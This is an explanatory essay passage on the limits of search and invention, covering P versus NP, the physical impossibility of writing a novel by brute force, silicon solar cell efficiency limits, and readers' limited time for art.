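If P and NP are different, both machines and people face a limit on search. If they are the same, and there is an algorithm fast enough to use, computers could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one.

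### Which limits apply to art and invention

A fast algorithm for NP problems would help with inventions that a program can check, such as a circuit design that has to meet a list of requirements, but it would not produce a great novel, because no program can check whether a novel is great.

Physics does rule out writing that novel by trying every possible text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^360,000 possible texts of 90,000 words. Even at Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per operation, the Sun's entire output over ten billion years would power fewer than 10⁶⁴ ordinary operations. A machine therefore has to judge which texts are worth writing, as a person does. Because the number of possible texts is finite, there is a best possible novel for any one reader and any fixed length, but, as with chess, this doesn't show how close people have come to it.

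Some inventions are already close to their physical limits. Physics limits an ordinary silicon solar cell to turning about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27%. No amount of intelligence could make that kind of cell much more efficient. Engineers get past this limit by stacking different materials, a new method with its own, higher limit. New drugs have more room for improvement, but trials limit how quickly anyone can find out what works.

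For art, the nearest limits are the audience's time and powers of judgement. Someone who reads a novel a week for sixty years finishes about 3,000, so a machine that wrote a billion good ones would add little to that person's reading.
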